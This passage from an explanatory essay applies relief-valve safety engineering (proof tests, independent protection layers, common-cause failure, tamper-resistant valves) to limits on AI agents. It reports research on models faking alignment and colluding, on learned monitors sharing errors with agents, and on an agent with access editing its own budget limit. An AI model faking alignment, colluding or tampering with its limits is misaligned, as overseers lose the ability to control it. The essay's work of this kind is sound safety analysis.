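All these averages depend on when the valves stuck, and a proof test reveals only when somebody found out.

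### Valves that are stuck from the start

*Analysis of Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data*, a 2008 conference paper, estimates from three large companies' records that 1 to 1.5 percent of valves were already stuck when installed, or when reinstalled after a test. The straight-line calculation omits these failures because it assumes that every valve works on the day of installation. The remaining valves failed in service at a rate of only 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. Most of the stuck valves found in later tests had therefore offered no protection since they were installed or reinstalled.

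To look for the cause, Bukowski, Gross and Goble (2013), in *Investigation of Adhesion Formation*, studied tests of 1,000 new valves with stainless-steel seats and discs. In 46 percent of the valves, the first opening took more pressure than the next three, which showed that the disc had been stuck to the seat. The two surfaces had stuck together in storage while the spring pressed on the disc. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, including cold welding, in which clean metal surfaces bond without heat, but they cannot yet predict which valves will stick.

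Most of these bonds were weak, and only four valves were stuck shut because of them. A fifth had a manufacturing defect. The bond adds to the force of the spring, so the valve opens when

p · A₁ = F + F_bond,

where F_bond is the force needed to separate the surfaces. A bond of 9 newtons, about 2 pounds, would raise the opening pressure of the 7-millimetre valve in the earlier example from 11 to about 13.3 bar. On a valve with a 25-millimetre opening, the same bond would add less than 0.2 bar. Low set pressures make the problem worse, because the same extra pressure is then a larger fraction of the total. All four stuck valves had openings of an inch or less and set pressures below 150 psi.

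Seat width also matters, because a wider seat gives the metals more surface to bond on. Bukowski, Gross and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Seat Width on Development of Adhesions*, grouped the small, low-pressure valves by seat width. None of the 230 valves with seats up to 0.03 inches wide was stuck, compared with 4 of the 251 with wider seats (1.6 percent). That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four failures, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 0.3 to 3 percent.

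Initial failure adds a term to the usual formula:

PFD_avg ≈ P₀ + (1 − P₀) · λT/2,

where P₀ is the chance that the valve is stuck when it enters service. Without P₀, a plant could make the average as small as it liked by testing more often. With it, the average can never fall below P₀. Suppose that P₀ is 1 percent and λ is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A four-year interval gives an average of about 1.17 percent, and halving the interval lowers it only to about 1.09.

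Testing each valve shortly before installation, as Savannah River does, should remove P₀, because a valve that has just opened is not stuck. But the surfaces may bond again while the valve sits unmoved in service, and nobody knows how quickly. If they do so within days or weeks, the test has little benefit.

The 2008 analysis found signs of wear after four to five years, beyond which the low failure rate no longer held. *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2018) reported that no data collected since then would justify longer intervals between tests.

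Other designs fail much less often. Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021), in *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, followed 271 valves of one soft-seated model at Savannah River over 15 years. They recorded one failure in about 9.3 million operating hours, or roughly 0.1 percent per valve per year. One failure is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it suggests a rate well below the 1.8 percent in the group most prone to sticking.

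### Layer of protection analysis

To decide whether a valve is reliable enough, an engineer also needs to know how often it will face a demand. Chemical companies developed a simple method for combining the two figures in the 1990s, called layer of protection analysis. As CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, describes it, the analyst chooses one accident, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and lists the independent protection layers that could stop it. The expected frequency of the accident is

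f_accident = f_event · PFD₁ · PFD₂ · …,

with one probability of failure on demand for each layer. If the result is too high, the plant needs another layer.

The method uses powers of ten because the data rarely support greater precision. AIChE's *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter from a handbook on the method, gives a relief valve a screening value of 1 in 100. Published figures range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. The screening value assumes a suitable design and proper inspection and maintenance, so it does not apply to a plant that never tests its valves.

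Suppose that a compressor's control loop fails once in ten years in a way that leaves the motor running. A switch that fails the other way only stops the air supply, so it does not count. The sum is

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year,

or one overpressure accident in a thousand years. An owner of a thousand such compressors should expect about one accident a year. Adding a separate high-pressure switch that fails one time in ten would bring the frequency down to one in ten thousand years for each machine.

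The multiplication is valid only if the valve is no more likely to be stuck when the control loop fails than at any other time. A cause common to both failures would make accidents more frequent than calculated. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) includes such causes among the complications in protecting CERN's particle accelerator.

In the Savannah River figures, the risk depends heavily on the valve. The valves most prone to sticking fail at a rate of 1.8 percent a year. With a test every 3.8 years, their average chance of failing when needed is about 3.3 percent, which gives an accident every 300 years. The soft-seated model, tested every four years, would give one accident in about 5,000 years. The screening value of 1 in 100 lies between the two, but it understates the risk by a factor of three for the small steel valves most prone to sticking.

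The calculation also assumes that demands are rare. Mitchell and colleagues apply the average only where inspections are at least twice as frequent as demands. If the control loop failed every week, a stuck valve would be needed within days, long before its next test, so testing more often would barely help. If we ignore wear from repeated opening, the accident rate would be close to the rate at which valves stick. At 0.5 percent a year, the rate that gives an average of 1 percent over four years, that means about one accident in 200 years.

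### Failure data for software limits

An engineer making the same calculation for an AI agent would need a probability of failure on demand for its spending cap or time limit. No figure comparable to the valve data seems to exist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same multiplication rule for layers of defence around generative systems, but says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

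Incident reports alone cannot show how often a limit fails when needed, because that also requires a count of the times it worked. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which AI agents overran their budgets, but the cases were chosen because something had gone wrong. Savannah River has a count of successes because it tests every valve, including the 98 percent that pass.

Khan also ran an experiment that resembles a proof test. An agent repeated a failing task under a two-cent spending cap, and Khan tested each limit 30 times in the same situation. Five existing limits let the agent overspend in every run, while a limit that set aside the estimated maximum cost before each call to the model always prevented overspending. However, Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the runs were nearly identical and 30 of them show little more than one would. The same limit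 also prevented overspending in all of a further 160 runs, most of them with the randomness restored.

A limit that failed independently in 1.9 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 160 runs without a failure. It would take about 300 clean runs to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, the screening value for a relief valve. These figures apply only to situations like those in the test.

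A proof test of a spending cap would use the deployed system with its current settings and permissions. A simple script would replace the agent and request charges as fast as the agent's permissions allow until the cap stopped it. Dividing the amount spent by the cap gives the equivalent of the valve's ratio R, so a $100 cap that let through $130 would have a ratio of 1.3. The tester should take the amount spent from the provider's bill, because a faulty cap might also record the spending incorrectly.

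The script would have to try more than one pattern of spending. A valve responds only to pressure, so raising the pressure slowly shows whether it will open, but a software limit may also depend on the timing of requests. In another of Khan's experiments, three agents sharing a budget overspent in all 30 runs because each checked the balance before the others had recorded their charges. A simple counter had worked perfectly with a single agent.

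Software does not rust, and a fault in its code is usually there from the first day. The closest parallel is a valve that is stuck when installed, so testing before deployment is especially valuable. Testing many copies of a program adds less than testing many valves, and may reveal no more than testing one copy, because identical copies contain the same fault.

A limit that works can fail when something around it changes. Khan's cap relies on the provider's prices staying as they were when the operator entered them, so a price rise could let the agent overspend without any change to the code. The operator would need to repeat the test after every change to the prices, the model, the permissions or the software that carries out the agent's requests, rather than every four years.

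## What the controller and its backstop must not share

The estimate of one overpressure accident in a thousand years holds only if the relief valve is equally likely to work whether or not the control loop has failed. The independence premise is meant to ensure this by requiring that whatever makes the controller fail does not also make the backstop fail.

### Separate parts, different technology and independent failures

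Two separate safeguards can still fail together if they depend on the same part. A compressor may have both an ordinary pressure switch and a high-pressure switch, each with its own diaphragm, springs and contacts, so a torn diaphragm in one leaves the other working. But both may stop the motor by cutting the voltage to the same motor starter. If the starter's contacts have welded shut, the motor keeps running even when both switches open correctly.

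Using a different technology for the backstop removes more of the causes of failure it shares with the controller. A relief valve releases pressure even when nothing can stop the compressor's motor. HSE recommends diverse technology to protect against common mode failures, in which several safeguards fail in the same way, and gives relief valves as an example.

The accident sum needs something stricter, which is statistical independence. Two failures A and B are independent if

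P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B),

which means that learning of one does not change the probability of the other. An engineer can confirm from a drawing that two devices have separate parts and use different technology. Both facts are good reasons to expect independence, but only a record of how often the devices fail together can show whether it holds.

### The tests in law and industry

The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014), usually called the Pressure Equipment Directive, says that safety accessories such as relief valves must not depend on the equipment's other functions, "unless their safety function cannot be affected by such other functions". Many relief valves have a hand lever for venting the tank, which the exception permits because pulling the lever can only open the valve. A computer that both runs the compressor and contains the high-pressure trip would not qualify, because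 one crash could disable both.

The Directive also lists design principles for safety accessories, including redundancy, diversity, self-diagnosis and fail-safe modes. A plain relief valve has no self-diagnosis, so somebody has to test it.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) applies a similar test to one accident at a time. According to *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a guide from the consultancy Primatech, a safeguard counts as an independent protection layer (IPL) only if its effectiveness does not depend on the event that started the accident or on any part of a layer already counted. A safeguard that needs an operator to act does not count if that operator's mistake started the accident, and one that runs on mains electricity does not count if a power cut started it. The same device can therefore be an independent layer for one accident and not for another. Where one cause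 could disable two layers, the analyst counts only one of them.

CCPS expects seven attributes of such a layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides, uses a shorter list and excludes equipment that is part of a failed control loop. Under that rule, the high-pressure switch doesn't count if the shared motor starter failed. In the slides' worked example, a control loop fails on a distillation column, and the analyst counts only the relief valve, not the control system's interlock or the operator. These tests classify devices as either independent or not, although two devices can be slightly dependent.

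### What a pressure switch and a relief valve may share

The workshop compressor's pressure switch and relief valve share no power supply, wiring, logic or sensor. HSE's guidance on independence also covers the two devices' surroundings and the people and procedures that maintain them. The switch and valve could still be linked in several ways through these.

Compressed air carries moisture, and some of it condenses in the tank. In an unheated building, water could freeze in the narrow pipe to the pressure switch, which would then keep sensing the old pressure and leave the motor running. On the same night, water under the relief valve's disc could freeze the disc to its seat. Moisture can also rust both devices, but rust develops slowly, and a proof test may find it in the valve before the switch fails.

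The same technician may adjust both devices with the same gauge. If the gauge reads 20 psi too low and the technician sets the switch to 190 psi and the valve to 200, the actual settings are 210 and 220. The 200 psi tank would then run above its rating every day with the valve shut, while the gauge showed no more than 190. A factory-set valve like the one on the workshop machine avoids this mistake.

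An error in the tank's rating is harder to catch. Suppose a designer miscalculates the thickness of the steel, and a tank marked for 200 psi can safely hold only 120. The switch stops the motor at 190 psi, and the valve is set to open at 200. Testing the two devices would not reveal the error, because both work correctly at settings based on the wrong rating.

An owner can dry the air, heat the room, calibrate the gauge and have a second engineer check the tank's design. Each measure removes a shared cause of failure that somebody has thought of, so engineers can work towards "no shared failure modes" but can never prove they have achieved it. Operating experience can limit how large the remaining dependence might be, but only slowly. Owners would need about 3,000 compressor-years without an overpressure accident to show with 95 percent confidence that a type of compressor has fewer than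 one per thousand compressor-years.

### Common cause failure and the beta factor

A common cause failure is the failure of two or more parts from one shared cause. Engineers often represent it with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a part's failures whose cause also disables the other parts. For the compressor, β is the fraction of control failures whose cause also jams the valve. The accident sum becomes

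f_accident = f_event · (β + (1 − β) · PFD).

In a fraction β of control failures the valve is certain to be stuck, and in the rest it is stuck with its usual probability.

Suppose that a shared cause is behind 5 percent of control failures. With one control failure in ten years and a valve that fails one time in a hundred, the sum is

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00595 per year,

or about one accident in 168 years. That is six times the independent figure, so the owner of a thousand compressors should expect about six accidents a year instead of one. Even a shared cause behind only 1 percent of control failures would double the accident rate.

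The formula also shows that reducing β would help more than buying a better valve. A valve ten times as reliable would lengthen the average time between accidents only from 168 to 196 years. Halving β, perhaps by drying the air or using a different maintenance crew, would lengthen it to about 290 years. No valve can bring the accident rate below β times the rate of control failures.

β is hard to determine. The 5 percent here is only an illustration, and proof tests like Savannah River's cannot supply the real figure because they are done on a test stand, away from the compressor. They measure how often valves stick, but not how often they stick when the control loop has also failed.

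### Programs that different people wrote

Programmers working separately can make the same mistake. Engineers learned this from N-version programming, a method meant to build reliable software from unreliable programs. Several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system follows the majority. If each of three programs fails on a small fraction p of inputs and the failures are independent, the majority fails on about 3p², so a failure rate of one in a thousand would fall to about three in a million.

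Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the best-known test of the assumption, from the mid-1980s. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

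The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. To find how often failures would coincide by chance, let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

P₀ = ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ · ∏_{j≠i} (1 − pⱼ),

and the probability that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. For these programs it predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

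Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always when a computer rounds the numbers. Others handled only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then was found in programs from both universities.

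Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programs were small, the testing inadequate and the programmers too loosely managed. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs that had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence. The relevant test is whether programs fail on the same input, which different-looking faults can cause. The UCLA team had not reported that test. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran it on 20 programs produced by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. The reply is persuasive on this point, though all these experiments used students and fairly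 small programs.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about 1 in a million. Voting therefore helped, though far less than it would have with independent failures, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that separate versions are useless.

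Experiments cannot show whether the independence assumption holds for the most critical software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace one. The target for critical aircraft systems is about one failure in a billion hours, and confirming it with 95 percent confidence would take some 340,000 years of operation without a failure.

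### Programs that AI wrote

AI coding agents make it easy to produce separate versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with 23 language models, each writing the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs.

The other 21 programs tended to fail on the same inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. One poor program with 10,469 failures accounts for about 85 of the expected 115, so the comparison understates how closely the others' failures matched. The most common mistake concerned the smallest circle that contains three points. Sometimes that circle passes through only two of them, but many programs always calculated the circle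 through all three. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by agents from different companies. Some rarer failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles.

Voting also reduced the average number of failures here, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority of their members made the same mistake.

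Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern using twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. They excluded problems too easy or too hard to be informative. On ordinary inputs, about 66 percent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, about 72 percent did.

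Voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all three came from the same model, this fell to 27 percent. Changing the wording of the request made almost no difference, so a developer who wants diverse programs should change the model instead. The result on edge cases is especially relevant to backstops, which act in unusual conditions.

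### Errors that language models share

Similar evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

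*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that missed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

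For safety, the most important question is how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2 percent. Chen also estimated this figure from how often each pair of models failed together, and got only 2.3 percent. Pairs cannot reveal the whole problem, because a few questions may defeat everybody. Chen represents this with a model in which all m systems fail together on a fraction π of questions and otherwise fail independently with probability a:

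P(all fail) = π + (1 − π) · aᵐ.

This has the same form as the accident sum with a beta factor. Adding systems shrinks the second term towards zero, but the total never falls below π.

The size of π depends on the task. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found essentially none that every model got wrong. When the models answered the same questions without seeing the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With only a few options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to pick the right answer by luck.

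### Whether alignment techniques fail together

If models share errors, the methods that developers use to make them safe might share weaknesses too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026), a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, examines this possibility. Many developers hope that several imperfect safety techniques will together give strong protection. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, ten techniques are no better than one. Under the beta-factor formula, if only 5 percent of each technique's failures come from a cause common to all ten, the joint failure rate is already about one in 200.

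Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
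- Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined results to train a stronger system.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

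| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
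| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five of the seven failure conditions, so using all three would add little protection if one of those five held. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only poor generalisation from training clearly affects both.

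The table records two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and it can't be used to calculate a beta factor. A shared condition means only that two techniques might both fail. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table rates iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the paper's text says it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai compared only techniques that shape the model itself. They left out monitoring and other outside controls, but consider these promising additional layers because they work so differently. A spending cap supports that view, because it does not depend on how training generalised, whether the model is pretending to be aligned, or how hard its work is to check. The cap could still fail if an operator found it inconvenient and raised it, or if an extremely capable agent found a way to interfere with it.

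### A fixed limit or a learned monitor

Instead of a fixed limit, a developer could use a learned monitor, a second AI model that reads an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look harmful. Evidence that models make the same errors is a reason to trust such a monitor less than its test score suggests. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It tended to overrate models from its own company more.

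Adding more monitors brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Kohli used a standard formula to convert k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · 0.391).

For nine judges this gives about 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. People disagreed on many of the items, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

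A fixed limit avoids this kind of shared error. Suppose an agent wrongly treats a paid data service as free and starts to call it ten thousand times. A monitor based on a similar model might make the same mistake and approve every call. A payment service that declines any charge that would take the total above $100 would still stop the spending, because it only compares the total with the limit and doesn't evaluate what the agent is doing.

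The limit and the agent can still share other sources of failure. If both run on one server, a single fault may affect both. If both take prices from the same out-of-date list, the agent will overspend and the cap will undercount the spending. Machines have a similar problem when a safety filter and a learned controller use the same estimate of the machine's position. An operator who misunderstands the task may also give the agent poor instructions and set the limit too high.

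None of these studies tested monitors on agents doing dangerous things, and recognising a harmful action may be easier or harder than judging sentences. A monitor can also detect a harmful email that no spending cap would stop because it costs almost nothing to send. The findings on voting suggest that even correlated safeguards add some protection, so a developer has good reason to use both a monitor and a fixed limit. In the accident sum, however, only the fixed limit should get full credit as an independent layer. The monitor should get little or no credit until somebody has measured how often it and the agent are wrong together.

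### When AI writes the backstop's code

AI now writes much of the world's new software, and a developer may well ask a language model to write the spending cap. The cap would still be a fixed program, but it could contain the same errors as the agent. Suppose a model treats failed requests as costing nothing. An agent based on that model retries them freely, and the cap that the model wrote does not count them. If the provider does charge for failed requests, the same error causes both the overspending and the cap's failure to stop it. This is a common-cause failure, even though the agent and the cap are separate programs.

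The developer still has advantages over someone relying on a learned monitor. The code does not change while the agent runs, and a simple cap may be short enough for a person to read in full. A developer can also prove that the code follows a stated policy, as Moon and Varshney did for their containment software. But such a proof would not have caught the mistake about failed requests if the policy had left them out.

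Tests can repeat the mistake too. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs, which found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made several of them fail together. They suggest that testers tend to overlook the same things as programmers. A model that writes both the cap and its tests may therefore never test a failed request. Comparing the cap's total with the provider's bill, as in a proof test, would reveal the error.

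A developer could also ask two models from different companies to write separate caps, and allow a charge only if it passes both. The agent could then overspend only if both caps failed on the same charge, but it would be stopped by mistake more often. Two caps written from the same incomplete instructions may regularly fail together, which would reduce the benefit. If the instructions include the cost of running the model but omit the fees for outside tools, both caps will probably omit those fees too, much as a switch and a valve based on the same miscalculated tank rating would both be set wrong. Giving the agent a prepaid account with a fixed balance and no credit would limit the fees for any tool paid from that account, even if nobody had listed them.

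## When the controller can reach or adapt to its limit

A prepaid account limits an agent's spending only while the agent cannot top it up. The inaccessibility premise therefore requires that the controller can neither disable its backstop nor adapt around it. Compressor makers took this requirement from steam engineering, where boiler operators could reach the safety valves and often had a reason to hold them shut.

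### Valves that crews held shut

On an early steam engine, the engineman also used the safety valve as a control. A weight on a lever held the valve shut, and sliding the weight along the lever changed the pressure at which the boiler could run. Anyone who could set the working pressure could therefore also remove the protection against excessive pressure.

In September 1803 one of the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at a building site in Greenwich. He described the accident in a letter, printed in *Life of Richard Trevithick*, after inspecting the wreck. The boy tending the engine had gone to catch eels and left a labourer in charge. The labourer saw the engine running too fast and stopped it, but did not remove a spanner that was holding down the safety valve's lever. The fire kept making steam, which the engine no longer used and the valve could not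 release. Three men died on the spot and a fourth soon afterwards.

A local historian's account, *Trevithick boiler explosion East Greenwich* (2024), describes a wedge of timber rather than a spanner. It also quotes *The Times*, which concluded that engineers should build safety valves so that "common workmen cannot stop them at their pleasure". The valve may not have been the only cause, because the boiler had become red hot the Sunday before and burnt its joints.

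Trevithick decided to fit two valves in future, along with a mercury pressure gauge that would blow out and release the steam if a valve stuck. By 1806 his boilers had one valve outside, which the engineman could adjust, and another sealed inside, where he could no longer reach it. The sealed valve had a fixed weight and opened at a higher pressure to protect the boiler.

Other builders went on using valves that a crew could hold down. The *Best Friend of Charleston*, the first locomotive built in the United States for public service, exploded in June 1831. *Explosion of "Best Friend"*, a chapter from an early railway history, reprints a newspaper report from the next day, which said that the fireman pressed on the safety valve while the engineer, Nicholas Darrell, was helping to arrange lumber cars. Darrell wrote in an 1869 letter that the noise of escaping steam had annoyed the fireman,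 who fastened the valve's lever down and sat on it.

The explosion killed the fireman, an enslaved man, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Best Friend of Charleston*. None of these accounts includes his version. Darrell was away from the engine during the accident and wrote about it from memory 38 years later, so his explanation of the motive deserves some caution. The railway afterwards required engineers to stay at their posts. It also put a flatcar piled with cotton bales between the locomotive and the passengers, as a barrier that nobody could disable from the footplate.

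In Darrell's account, the fireman only wanted quiet. Locomotive crews had a stronger motive, because higher boiler pressure gave them more power, and the Science Museum Group's *Safety valve* confirms that they sometimes adjusted their valves to get it. Operators have a reason to tamper with a limit if it acts often and they lose something each time.

### Ramsbottom's lever

A crew still needs some access to a safety valve, if only to check that it hasn't stuck. *Safety Valves*, in The Engineer's And Mechanic's Encyclopaedia, therefore gives the rule that the engineer should be able to raise the valve but have "no means of holding it down". Many ships of the time broke this rule, because their valves were held down by weights above deck, where anyone could add more weight.

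The English railway engineer John Ramsbottom designed a lever that crews could not misuse. His paper *On an Improved Safety Valve* (1856) describes two valves of equal size side by side, with a bar resting across both. A single spring pulls the bar down midway between the valves. One end of the bar extends past the nearer valve to form a handle.

The bar works like a seesaw. Suppose that a fireman pushes the handle down to keep the steam in. The bar pivots on the nearer valve, which presses that valve more firmly shut but tends to lift the far end. The farther valve now has less force holding it down, so it opens at a lower pressure than before. If the fireman pulls the handle up instead, the nearer valve opens early. Let S be the pull of the spring, d the distance between the valves, H the downward push and b the distance from the nearer valve to the hand. The loads on the valves are

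far valve: S/2 − H · b/d

near valve: S/2 + H · (1 + b/d).

Ramsbottom describes two 3-inch valves that open at 80 psi, each under a load of about 565 pounds. If the valves are 12 inches apart and the fireman pushes down on the handle with 50 pounds of force, 36 inches beyond the nearer valve, the far valve's load falls to 415 pounds and it opens at about 59 psi. The near valve would then open at about 108 psi. Pulling up at the same point with the same force makes the near valve open at about 52 psi. No push or pull on the handle can raise the opening pressure of both valves, although one open valve releases less steam than two.

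Someone could still increase the load on both valves by tightening the spring, so Ramsbottom put a shoulder on the adjusting bolt that meets a stop at the maximum load. A weight on the bar between the valves would also hold both down, so he suggested covering the whole arrangement with a brass funnel.

Half a century later, the design was the most common type on British locomotives, and The Locomotive Publishing Company's *The Locomotive Of Today* (1904) still described it as "difficult to tamper with". The handbook also describes washers that let a crew release steam early but made it almost impossible to exceed the fixed pressure without leaving obvious signs. An older type, with a spring balance on a long lever, was easier to hold down, and the handbook recommended adding a smaller, locked valve as a safeguard.

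A small locked valve meets the inaccessibility premise but may fail the capacity premise. Where a locomotive had a third valve, it was usually 2 inches across and the two main valves were 3 inches each, so it had only about two-ninths of their combined area. If a crew had held both main valves shut, the third would have opened on time but might have been too small to relieve the pressure.

### The wrongly assembled valve at Cardiff

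Ramsbottom's design could not protect a boiler from mistakes in maintaining the valve. On the night of 20 April 1909, a driver on the Rhymney Railway in Wales found his locomotive's pressure gauge at its maximum of 200 psi, although the safety valve normally opened at about 145 to 150 psi. *Boiler burst on the Rhymney Railway* attributes this to incorrect reassembly after maintenance, which had locked the valve shut. A fitter had repaired a joint on the valve's housing that day. He told the inquest that he had put everything back properly and that nobody had asked him to examine the valve itself.

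The driver assumed that the gauge was reading too high. He reported it to the night fitter, who consulted the foreman and came back to say that all was right. Soon after the engine left, the injectors, which force water into the boiler, stopped working. The driver returned to the shed, and the boiler exploded when he had gone only a few yards from the engine, killing three men.

The inquest jury blamed a sudden flow of cold water onto overheated plates. The official railway inquiry rejected that theory, citing experiments in which cold water made the pressure fall, and found that the valves had been wrongly assembled. The inquiry's explanation also fits the gauge reading and the failed injectors better.

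A cover and a well-placed spring stop a fireman with a spanner from tampering with a relief valve, but a fitter has to be able to remove them. Similarly, an agent without the password to the budget settings can't change its spending cap, but an engineer who updates the payment software can accidentally leave the cap disconnected, and the agent will then run without one. People can also easily explain away an unusual reading when they all trust the safeguard.

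### Rules against blocking the valve

To prevent tampering, the current US Code of Federal Regulations forbids a valve of any type between an air receiver and its safety valve. It also requires that safety devices cannot readily be made inoperative "by any means, including the elements", which covers frost and rain as well as people. The word "readily" allows for maintenance, because a technician with the right tools can disable any valve.

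An engineer in Houston noticed that the first provision, which looks absolute, conflicts with another requirement in the same rules. Owners must install safety valves according to the 1968 edition of the ASME code, and an appendix to that edition allowed a stop valve between a vessel and its relief valve. OSHA (1981), the US workplace safety agency, replied that the appendix was only general information, but that a state or city applying the ASME code could authorise such a valve. If the valve met the appendix's conditions, the agency would regard it as "de minimis", a departure too slight to matter. OSHA also explained that the conflict arose because the prohibition came from a 1938 standard that referred to the 1937 ASME code, which had no such exception.

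In 2000 OSHA struck out parts of the letter that no longer matched its policy, so the letter is not a reliable guide to what the agency would accept now. The prohibition is still in force.

The argument for a stop valve is a good one. Plants that fit one normally lock it open and close it only while the relief valve is away for testing, so they can test without emptying the vessel. Easier testing improves reliability. But if someone forgets to reopen the stop valve, the relief valve is useless. If the stop valve is closed for a fraction c of the time that the receiver is in use, the chance of failure on demand is

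c + (1 − c) · PFD.

Suppose testing twice as often cuts the relief valve's own average probability of failure from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The whole gain disappears once c reaches about 0.5 percent, or a little under two days a year.

A lock on the stop valve only restricts who can close it, so the protection depends on who can get the key. Similarly, an AI agent that can log in with its operator's account can change any limit that the operator can.

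### Access and motive

Some controllers cannot change their limit. The compressor policy that Bezold and colleagues trained chooses which machines run and how fast. No combination of those settings can turn the screw on a relief valve, whatever the policy has learned. An engineer can confirm this from a list of the policy's outputs.

Other controllers could change their limit but have no reason to. An agent might have permission to edit the file that contains its budget, yet complete a thousand tasks without editing it because none came near the limit. That record is weak evidence about what the agent would do on a task that needs $120 when the budget is $100, because that task may be the first to give it a reason to change the limit.

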